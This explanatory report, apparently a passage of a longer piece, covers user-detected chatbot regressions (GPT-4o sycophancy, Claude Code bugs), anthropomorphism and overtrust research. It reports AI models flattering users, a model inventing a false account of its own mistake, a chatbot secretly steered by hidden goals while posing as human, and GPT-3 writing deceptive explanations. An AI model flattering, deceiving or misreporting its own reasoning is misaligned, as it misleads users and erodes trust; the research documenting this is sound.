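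OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its fuller account, OpenAI added that it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates. It also promised to block a release over problems such as deception or personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good.

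In a later case, users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began counting its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the count. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, although no test had revealed a problem.

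OpenAI later traced most of the goblin mentions to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions. A training reward for that personality had favoured metaphors about creatures, and these had spread to replies that didn't use the personality. However, the users had complained that ChatGPT was too familiar, and goblins may have had little to do with what bothered them.

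### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding product, in which a model reads and edits a programmer's files. As users complained in spring 2026 that it had got worse, Anthropic eventually found three separate causes:

| Change | Dates | Symptoms | What tests showed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Seemed less intelligent | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits |
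| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | No fault |
| Limit on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | No decline |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At the high setting it sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. In this case the tests had detected that medium lowered quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. Anthropic added notices about the setting, but most people stayed on medium. After more complaints, it restored the old default.

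The bug came from an attempt to make old conversations faster to resume. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made each edit. If a user had been away for more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the old reasoning once. Instead, it discarded all but the most recent block on every turn for the rest of the session, so the model had less and less record of its reasons as it worked. Some users had also complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because the missing text prevented the system from reusing work it had already done.

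The third change was an instruction in the system prompt to write at most 25 words between actions and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks.

Staff had trouble reproducing the faults. Many were using a different version of Claude Code from the public one, and the bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also obscured it. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, the complaints seemed to describe a broad, erratic decline. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause of the bug, which had passed human and automated code reviews. Anthropic later had its models review the faulty code with the surrounding code available, and Opus 4.7 found the bug while Opus 4.6 didn't.

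Anthropic tested the effect of the length limit by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. Willison (2026) concluded that these complaints were "grounded in real problems", though in 2023 he had suspected that complaints about GPT-4 were due to fading novelty.

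### How many tasks reveal a three-point drop?

Anthropic doesn't say what success rate the 3% drop started from. Suppose that the model completed 90% of tasks before the change and 87% after it. The usual formula for the number of independent tasks needed on each side is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 keeps the false alarm rate at 5% for a test that looks for a change in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The numbers work out as follows:

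n ≈ 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770

To detect the drop reliably, a programmer who gives the model ten tasks a day would need about 177 days of records from before the change and as many from after it. The length limit lasted four days, long enough for only 40 tasks. Compared with 40 tasks from before the change, the expected difference is about one extra failure. A statistical test would detect the drop about 7% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate. Roughly a quarter of such programmers would see their success rate go up.

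A company can detect a decline more easily by giving both versions the same tasks. Kübler and colleagues' test looks only for a decline, and under its rule about 690 tasks would be enough if a tenth of the results flipped between versions. Users can't usually do this because the old version is no longer available.

Users can pool their records instead. A hundred programmers with 18 tasks each before and after the change would have enough data, if they counted successes as well as failures and the tasks were independent. Tasks from one project often aren't independent, because one misunderstanding can spoil several of them, so the programmers would need more tasks than this.

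Larger faults are much easier to detect. If the bug that discarded reasoning cut success within affected sessions from 90% to 60%, the formula gives only 29 tasks on each side. A fault that someone can reproduce on demand may need no statistics. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find the problems.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, read five transcripts in which the model had invented details such as a version number. The user had set effort to high, but the model had done no reasoning on the turns with invented details, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. The probable cause was adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason. Adaptive thinking wasn't one of the three causes in Anthropic's later account, so that list may be incomplete.

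### Faults that affect a few requests

Anthropic had a similar problem the year before, in August 2025, when users began to report worse replies from Claude. At first, the company found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation. It began investigating in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run its models.

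From 5 August, the first bug sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the bug more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with a change that seemed ordinary.

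A test that averages over all requests is poor at detecting a fault like this. Suppose the wrong server lowered the success rate from 90% to 70%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate would fall by only 0.16 percentage points, and by the formula a test would need about 555,000 tasks on each side to detect the drop. With 16% affected, it would need about 1,570. But once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's next requests tended to go there too. Someone stuck on that server would have experienced the full drop of 20 percentage points, which takes about 59 tasks on each side to detect. A few users could therefore be right about a serious decline that barely changed the average, while others truthfully replied that their Claude was working normally.

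The second bug occasionally caused obvious errors, such as Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English questions, or syntax errors in code. The third sometimes removed the most probable next token from the choices available to the model. This depended on factors such as batch size, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Anthropic first found the third bug in Claude Haiku 3.5. User reports then led the company to suspect that it also affected Claude Opus 3, and on 12 September it added that model to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025).

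Anthropic gives two main reasons why its evaluations missed the bugs. The results were noisy, and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it can still complete a test task after a bad token. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic had reported earlier bugs that affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

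### Wrong about the cause

In all three cases, many users were right that something had changed, but they were less reliable at identifying what had changed and why, even when they had plenty of data.

benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, used Claude to analyse logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions from one developer's projects. Between early February and mid-March 2026, the number of files the model read for each edit it made fell from 6.6 to 2.0. What appears to be the same analysis, posted on GitHub by Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD, became the best-known complaint about the product, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*.

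The logs support the impression that the model had started to edit code without reading enough of it first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes the symptoms as a close match for Anthropic's three causes. The dates match less closely, because the weekly figure had already fallen from 6.3 to 2.8 by mid-February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. Adaptive thinking, which became the default on 9 February, might explain part of that fall. The developer also went from running at most three sessions at a time in February to running five to ten or more in early March, which may have caused some of the later trouble.

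The developer blamed the decline on Anthropic hiding the model's reasoning from users, a change that rolled out over the same days in March. Cherny, in an earlier post as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, but confirmed that the default effort had gone down. The developer was therefore probably right that the model was thinking less, but blamed the wrong one of two changes made within days of each other.

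The analysis also inferred that Anthropic was rationing the model's thinking when its servers were busy, because the ratio between the hours of the day with the most and least estimated thinking had grown from 2.6 to 8.8. But the estimate for the highest hour was based on only 13 blocks of reasoning, and the next highest on only 50, while most of the others had several hundred. Without those two hours, the ratio falls back to about 2.6, which removes most of the evidence for rationing.

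Many people suspected that Anthropic was deliberately degrading its models because it was short of computing power. Nolan found some evidence of a shortage, including outages and stricter limits at busy times, but an Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company made its models worse to meet demand, as it had in 2025. Anthropic says the bugs in both years were accidents. However, it deliberately lowered the default effort, knowing that this would slightly reduce quality, so people who suspected a decision were partly right. Anthropic says that it wanted to shorten waits and make users' limits last longer, and that a message in the program announced the change. Outsiders can't tell whether it also wanted to save money.

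The GPT-4o update prompted similar suspicions. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, reported that a surprising number of respected people in AI believed OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and withdrew the update only because of the reaction. Lambert, who researches training methods, thought the flattery was an error of training and evaluation. These views may be closer than they seem, because OpenAI was tracking how often people came back and HH did well on that measure. A commercial goal could therefore have favoured flattery without anyone asking for it.

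Companies do sometimes secretly weaken a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that reduced the quality of its help with building advanced AI models, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics discovered this within hours from a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document. After they objected, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. The company had expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, so without the document, users would have had little chance of recognising the limit from their conversations.

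### Complaints that nobody confirmed

The cases in which a company investigated, found a fault and published the details are a selected sample, so they can't show how often a wave of complaints is right. Most waves are never publicly investigated, and complaints can increase because people's standards rise while the model stays the same.

An investigation of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, had a less clear result. Complaints increased around the launch of a new model in September 2025, and the company had a group of engineers spend a week testing possible causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that they found no single large problem, but that some older hardware performed slightly worse and a bug had made replies switch language mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions. More sessions had also grown so long that the software had to summarise them to make room, and accuracy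 fell with each summary. Users could therefore have been getting worse results without the model itself having declined.

Even this investigation may have missed something. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch), a developer describes reporting a fault in the Codex program in January 2026, along with its cause and a way to reproduce it. The fault first reached users on 1 October, a month before the engineers published their findings but too late to explain the complaints from September.

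A fault found after complaints may not have caused them. Services this complex probably contain some fault at any given time, and a determined search will often find one. The Claude Code findings are more convincing because the symptoms fit the causes. For example, a model that had lost its earlier reasoning seemed forgetful. A fall in complaints after each fix would be stronger evidence, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published those figures for these incidents. We also don't know how many faults of similar size passed without a wave of complaints, so we can't calculate the share of such faults that complaints reveal.

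## How does treating a chatbot as a person distort judgement?

People who feel that a chatbot is sulking, or who trust it because it seems to care, are judging it by habits they learned from dealing with people. People did the same with much simpler programs. *ELIZA* (1966), by Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, describes a program that held typed conversations by finding a keyword in the user's sentence, splitting the sentence with a matching template, and putting one of the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could take the word between "you" and "me" and answer, "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it gave an all-purpose remark or a reply it had stored earlier.

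Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because therapists can get away with appearing to know nothing about the world. When a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that the patient supplies that reason and also credits the listener with knowledge and insight.

*Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) explains that in a sample conversation about a boyfriend and a father, every reply from the program except the last responded only to the sentence before it. Readers who had followed a thread up to then had supplied the connections themselves. Weizenbaum also described his secretary, who had watched him develop the program and knew it was a machine. After typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. People now call the tendency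 to credit a simple program with understanding or feelings the ELIZA effect.

Weizenbaum thought that a strange reply could even raise a user's opinion of a program when it should lower it. A user who can't make sense of the reply may invent a cleverer reason for it. In his view, the good impression collapses only when these excuses become too elaborate.

### How many people think chatbots have minds?

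In November 2026, about 17% of Americans thought some current AIs were sentient, according to Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). The figure was 18% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the margin of error is about three points. More people saw AI as having feelings in 2023 than in 2021, but the share had returned to its 2021 level by 2026. Chatbot use grew greatly over those years, so familiarity evidently hasn't made the belief more common.

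*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) cites two surveys with much higher figures, from 2024 and 2025, in which most participants said that ChatGPT was conscious. Experts generally either think that current chatbots aren't conscious or consider the evidence inconclusive. The paper observes that people who call a chatbot conscious may be in quite different states of mind, which nobody has systematically distinguished. One person may firmly believe it, while another is describing how the conversation feels. Differences in the questions and the people surveyed may also explain part of the gap, so neither 17% nor "most" is a good estimate of how many users a human-like chatbot would mislead.

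People's views of the chatbots they use may matter more. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Americans who had used a chatbot in the past six months for purposes such as entertainment, personal advice or company, a group that made up 27% of adult internet users. Of these, 43% said that AI understands them as a person, and 36% said that it cares about their well-being. That is at least 12% and 10% of all adult internet users.

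Feeling understood doesn't seem to stop everyone from noticing faults, since 35% of the group said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much. However, the published figures don't show whether these were the same people who felt understood. One respondent wrote that AI doesn't care, but "is good at making me feel like it does". Like Weizenbaum's secretary, this person could respond to a program as if it were listening while knowing that it wasn't.

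### Two kinds of mistake

Anthropomorphism can cause false alarms. When a friend's messages suddenly turn short and formal, it is reasonable to suspect that the friend is annoyed or hiding something. The gardener who gets a short, formal reply after mentioning her neighbour may likewise suspect that the chatbot resents being contradicted or is avoiding the subject, but chance or a switch to another model could produce the same reply.

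*Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of research on human-like design, reports that Americans tend to read "maybe" as polite, while Koreans tend to read it as evasive. A chatbot's "maybe" could therefore arouse suspicion in Korea but go unnoticed in the United States.

Anthropomorphism can also lead people to miss errors. A person who speaks fluently and in detail about a subject usually knows something about it, so listeners have good reason to trust them somewhat. A language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong, including when it explains its own mistakes.

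Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, give an example in which a user asked a model for the SHA-256 hash of a number, which is a string of characters produced by a fixed calculation. The model got it wrong. When the user asked why, the model said it had probably confused the answer with another hash in its cache. Questioned further, it said it had been lazy and overconfident, and thanked the user for forcing it to do real work. Brosnahan and Lipińska consider this account false because they hold that the model has no such memories or deliberations to report. A user who caught the wrong hash, as this one did, could still believe the explanation and might then expect a reprimand to produce the right hash, when the reliable remedy is to run a program that does the calculation.

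Brosnahan and Lipińska also argue that a user may take an inconsistency as a sign that a real mind is being held back, as we would expect from Weizenbaum's remark about strange replies. Their argument is philosophical and mainly concerns the rare users who develop delusions, so it can't show how often ordinary users explain away inconsistencies this way.

### A chatbot with hidden goals

Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, tested how 22 adults interpreted a human-like chatbot called "Day" while chatting with it for an average of 26 days. Participants knew that Day was an AI, but it was instructed to present itself as human. Before each session, one language model read the person's whole chat history and wrote a profile of them and goals for the conversation. A second model wrote the replies.

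Day also followed one of two strategies that the researchers kept secret. With the "vertical" strategy, it kept pursuing a topic even if the person tried to avoid it. With the "horizontal" strategy, it followed the person's cues, got "bored" and changed the subject. The strategy depended only on the date, and 18 participants experienced both.

In a final interview, participants went through their own chats, read excerpts from other people's, and then saw the profile, goals and strategies behind Day's replies. Sixteen of the 22 had thought Day was adjusting to their feedback. After the reveal, 11 of the 22 looked back on such moments more critically. One had thought that Day "learned I didn't want to go deeper", but this participant had been talking to the horizontal version, which didn't go deep with anyone. Three laughed at themselves for changing their own behaviour to try to influence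 Day. But 16 still credited Day with responding to them.

Those 16 were partly right. Day's profiles and goals did depend on what each person had written, and any language model's tone depends partly on the conversation so far. Their mistake was to explain a particular habit, such as keeping the conversation superficial, as a reaction to them. They had little chance of discovering this from their own chats, because if someone keeps giving evasive answers, a fixed strategy can look the same to them as a reaction to those answers. To tell the two apart, that person would have to answer differently for a while or see how Day responded to somebody else.

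Eleven participants also said that Day, which did have hidden goals, sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. But the study had no comparison group that talked to a chatbot without hidden goals, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Some of the 11 might have said the same about such a chatbot.

Treating Day as a person also affected how people tested it. One participant had been feeding it absurd claims, but stopped because "it felt like I was being mean to someone". Another felt they had to make up for hurting its feelings. Users who hold back to spare a chatbot's feelings lose a useful way to find its faults.

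Pretending to be human sometimes made Day less convincing. Five participants objected when it described physical acts, such as having just made coffee, and one of them said they would distrust an AI that pretended to be a real person. Another said Day's claim to have eaten lunch made the conversation less immersive.

The counts are rough. Yun and colleagues recruited participants, whose average age was 24, through personal contacts. Two researchers discussed each interview until they agreed on how to interpret it, and didn't measure how well their independent judgements agreed.

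### Do human-like features make people less critical?

If human-likeness causes overtrust, the features that make a chatbot seem more human should make people trust it more. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that this is only partly true. In the study, 115 people, mostly students, chatted with versions of Gemini 2.0 about an assigned topic, such as biology or relationship advice. For about half of them, the researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence to low, medium or high in every combination. For the others, they varied its cognitive empathy (inferring what the user feels) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling). Participants rated each version on seven-point scales.

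| Feature raised from lowest to highest level | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---:|---:|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant effect | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant effect |

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust but no clear effect on how human the chatbot seemed. Expressing shared feelings made the chatbot seem more human but no more trustworthy. Most of the increases came between the low and medium levels, so making an already friendly chatbot friendlier had little further effect. According to the paper's abstract, personal topics strengthened the effects, but no difference between individual topics remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

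The effect of competence on trust may be reasonable, because a more capable and coherent chatbot may deserve more trust. The effect of warmth is more worrying, since a friendly tone doesn't make a claim about biology more likely to be true, but it was about a quarter as large. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) draws the standard distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a choice about what to do. Kadambi and colleagues measured only trust, so their results don't show whether anyone accepted a wrong answer. To find out whether warmth makes people miss errors, they would have had to plant errors in the warm and cold versions and compare how many errors people caught in each.

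According to research reviewed in *Humanizing Machines*, first-person and emotional language can also raise users' trust in a chatbot. Such language makes the chatbot's output seem more credible and less risky. A single failure then causes more anger and dissatisfaction than it otherwise would, because users expected more. They may therefore complain too little about a human-like chatbot before its first obvious mistake and too much afterwards. By then, they may have become readier to complain without getting better at detecting mistakes.

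### Finding a story in a model's reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in the first person and with phrases such as "Hmm" or "Wait". People can easily read this text as a record of thinking. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg tested whether readers could tell which earlier sentences had influenced a later one in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025).

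They used reasoning that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for 15 easy maths problems. To establish the right answers, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time, left everything else in place, and had the model write the later sentence again at temperature zero. In symbols, sentence s_c influences sentence s_t if

M(q, all sentences before s_t) ≉ M(q, the same sentences without s_c)

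Here q is the problem, M is the model's next sentence, and ≉ means the two versions differ in meaning. The researchers used another language model to judge whether they differ, on a scale from 0 to 10, and discarded borderline cases.

Each of the 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 questions. They saw the reasoning up to a target sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences would change it if removed. They also saw a hint showing how the changed sentence would begin. Participants averaged 29% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best scored 48%. People with scientific training or experience of AI did no better than others, nor did those who took longer over a question.

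One problem asks how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though most readers would probably choose the earlier sentence that restates the length of a sprint. When the researchers removed the "Hmm" sentence, the model wrote about what to find first instead. The restatement made no difference, possibly because the model could still get the number from the problem.

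Treating a chatbot as a person helps to explain why people misread its reasoning text. Readers look for a sentence that would give a person grounds for the next one, and they usually find one. But a model's next sentence can depend on a phrase that a reader would skip as filler. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, yet the most popular choice was right only 40% of the time. Participants were correct 38% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3, which is slightly worse than guessing.

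The experiment defines influence narrowly. If two passages supply the same number, deleting either may change nothing, so the test counts neither as an influence even if the model used both. A changed sentence may also leave the final answer the same. A reader who chose the restatement could be right about what justifies the calculation but wrong about what prompted the next sentence. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using the text to explain why a model wrote something, but it provides little evidence about whether people can find a mathematical error in the reasoning or notice an openly stated intention to deceive.

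### Are mental terms the problem?

People can describe a system in mental terms without believing that it has feelings. Yun and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's theory of the intentional stance, in which people predict what a system will do by assuming that it acts on beliefs and desires. A chess player who thinks a program wants to protect its queen can anticipate some of its moves without deciding whether it has a mind. By the same argument, saying that a chatbot has a character or an aim is harmless if the description predicts its behaviour, but it is a mistake to draw further conclusions without evidence.

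Weizenbaum took a similar view of the word "understanding", arguing in his 1967 paper that no person fully understands another, so a machine can only be said to understand something well enough for a particular purpose. He could therefore call the continuity of ELIZA's sample conversation an illusion without ruling out machine understanding.

When people have detected faults well, they have sometimes described the model in mental terms. OpenAI employees found a version of GPT-4o too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, a problem that the company's release tests missed. *The Assistant Axis* found measurable changes in a model's activations that correspond to slipping out of character. Participants who felt that the chatbot Day wanted depth had good reason to expect it to return to a topic they had tried to drop. They kept using this sort of language after seeing Day's instructions,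 so their wording didn't depend on a mistake about how Day worked.

The descriptions failed when people used them to explain a single reply or to guess what would change it. "Day likes to change the subject" accurately summarized the horizontal version, but "Day has learned that I don't want to go deeper" implied that Day would have gone deeper with someone more willing, which it wouldn't have. In the hash example, "lazy" wrongly implied that the model would get the answer right if it tried harder.

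This mostly supports the defence, but word choice may still matter because some words encourage unsupported conclusions. Calling a reply evasive suggests that there is something to hide, while saying that it didn't answer the question leaves the reason open. Neither Yun and colleagues nor Levy and colleagues compared people who used mental terms with people who avoided them, so we can't tell from their results how much difference the words make. Levy's participants might have done just as badly if they had thought of the reasoning as machine output, since they would still have looked for logical connections between the sentences.

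A user can test an explanation based on a chatbot's feelings or motives by checking what it predicts. Suppose a gardener thinks a chatbot turned curt because she contradicted it. She can repeat the conversation several times in new chats, contradicting it in only half of them. If the curt replies come mostly after contradictions, she has found a real pattern, though not proof of resentment. If they are equally common whether or not she contradicts it, she has no reason to think the contradiction caused them.

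## Why do people trust chatbots more than they should?

People trust chatbots too much partly because they mistake them for something like a person. They also trust an answer because it is long and confident, gives reasons, or agrees with them, and sometimes because accepting it saves them the work of finding their own.

### How much trust is too much?

Ideally, people would trust an answer in proportion to its chance of being right. Someone who is 80% confident in each of 100 answers trusts them the right amount if about 80 are right, and far too much if only 50 are.

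Often, though, a person has to accept an answer or reject it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. The same people can do both. In an experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system gave the right advice in 75% of trials. Out of every 100 trials, participants responded as follows:

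| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right advice | 54.2 | 20.8 | 75 |
| Wrong advice | 15.3 | 9.7 | 25 |

Participants accepted 61% of the wrong advice and rejected 28% of the right advice, which gives a d-prime of only about 0.3. They made the appropriate choice 64% of the time and would have done better by accepting everything. With a more detailed interface, people accepted more of the right advice (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4%, down from 43.8%). The extra detail made them more willing to accept advice but not much better at judging it.

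Accepting a wrong answer isn't always a sign of overtrust. If a model is right 95% of the time, a user who can't check its answers does best to accept all of them, including the 5% that are wrong. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) warns that measures based on outcomes can't separate such reasoned reliance from blind compliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* is stricter, and doesn't count reliance as appropriate if the user just goes along with an accurate system. That standard makes sense for people who can check the answers, but it is fairer to ask those who can't how likely they think each answer is to be right.

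### Long and confident answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the probability the model itself assigned to each answer being right, which users don't normally see. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the model's explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

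Steyvers and colleagues sorted these estimates into bands and calculated the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (n_m / N) × |confidence_m − accuracy_m|

Here n_m is the number of estimates in band m, and N is the total. Suppose someone gives 20 answers a 90% chance of being right and 20 others a 50% chance. If 12 of the first group and 10 of the second are right, the gaps are 0.30 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.15. The researchers also calculated the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one.

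| | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| AUROC, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| AUROC, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

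People who read the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than guessing at telling which answers were right, whichever model wrote them. On the multiple-choice questions, most of their calibration error came from overconfidence. This calibration error was much smaller for GPT-4o mini, where people's estimates were nearly as well calibrated as the model's own.

The choice of questions may have exaggerated the overtrust. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of model confidence, which included unusually many hard ones. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of those the participants saw. A participant who knew the model's usual accuracy and expected it here would have seemed to overtrust it. This can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which was right about half the time on both the full set and the selection.

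A second experiment varied the explanations. People were more confident in answers with long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, than in answers with short ones of 24 to 34 words. They were least confident when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was. But the AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, so the extra words raised trust without helping people judge the answers.

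Expressions of doubt strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest when the explanation began "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". People therefore understood doubt when the model expressed it, but ordinary explanations rarely conveyed how confident the model was. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for this, but tested neither. Training on human preferences may reward convincing explanations, or a model that has committed to an answer may tend to continue with text that supports it.

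The last column of the table shows the results when the wording matched the model's confidence. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. They also chose the cut-offs for "not sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data, which makes the results look better than they should. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the calibration error for GPT-3.5 was 0.20 and the AUROC was 0.65, still better than with ordinary explanations.

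Knowing which answers were doubtful didn't help people find the right ones. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also gave their own answers, which were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. When participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

Wording that honestly conveys a model's confidence would also help less if that confidence is too high. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that recent models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A user who took the models' stated confidence at face value would overtrust them most on difficult questions.

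### Persuasive reasons

An explanation can also persuade people by giving them reasons. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) measured how much more persuasive a verdict is when it comes with a reason. They asked 589 Americans to rate 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system said the statement was true or false, and participants could revise their rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason for it. Each participant got both honest and deceptive feedback.

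GPT-3 wrote the explanations by completing the phrase "This is true because" or "This is false because". The researchers selected 28 news headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation, and checked the facts and logic themselves.

A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive reason increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points. About 70% of the combined effect came from the system calling a headline true or false.

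Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They hadn't planned this comparison, and part of the difference may come from the rating scale. Someone who gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. The comparison between deceptive verdicts with and without reasons doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that reasons persuade.

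Danry and colleagues found that bad logic made deceptive explanations less persuasive when they supported false headlines, but made no clear difference when they argued against true ones. They called an explanation logically invalid if it could be true without establishing the verdict. To invent an example, an explanation might say that a mayor must have banned cycling because the town has few cycle lanes. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation supporting them was invalid, which is about as much as adding a reason had increased belief. Visible contradictions similarly cancelled the persuasive effect of explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

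People who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were no less likely to be misled by deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation. Steyvers and colleagues also found no sign that people who rated their own expertise highly were better at judging a model's answers.

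GPT-3 is several generations old. Current models can probably write more convincing reasons for a false claim, though they also make fewer false claims unless told to. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a persuasive falsehood, but not how often they will encounter one.

### Agreement and flattery

People may find a reason especially convincing if it supports what they already want to believe. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this with advice about personal conflicts. The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who behaved badly, readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

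Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the sycophantic version, on scales of about seven points:

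| Rating | Imagined dilemma, experiment 1 | Imagined dilemma, experiment 2 | Own conflict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People preferred the adviser that made them less willing to apologise. The sycophantic replies also affected what people wrote to the other person in the dilemma. Of the participants who had read a sycophantic reply, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

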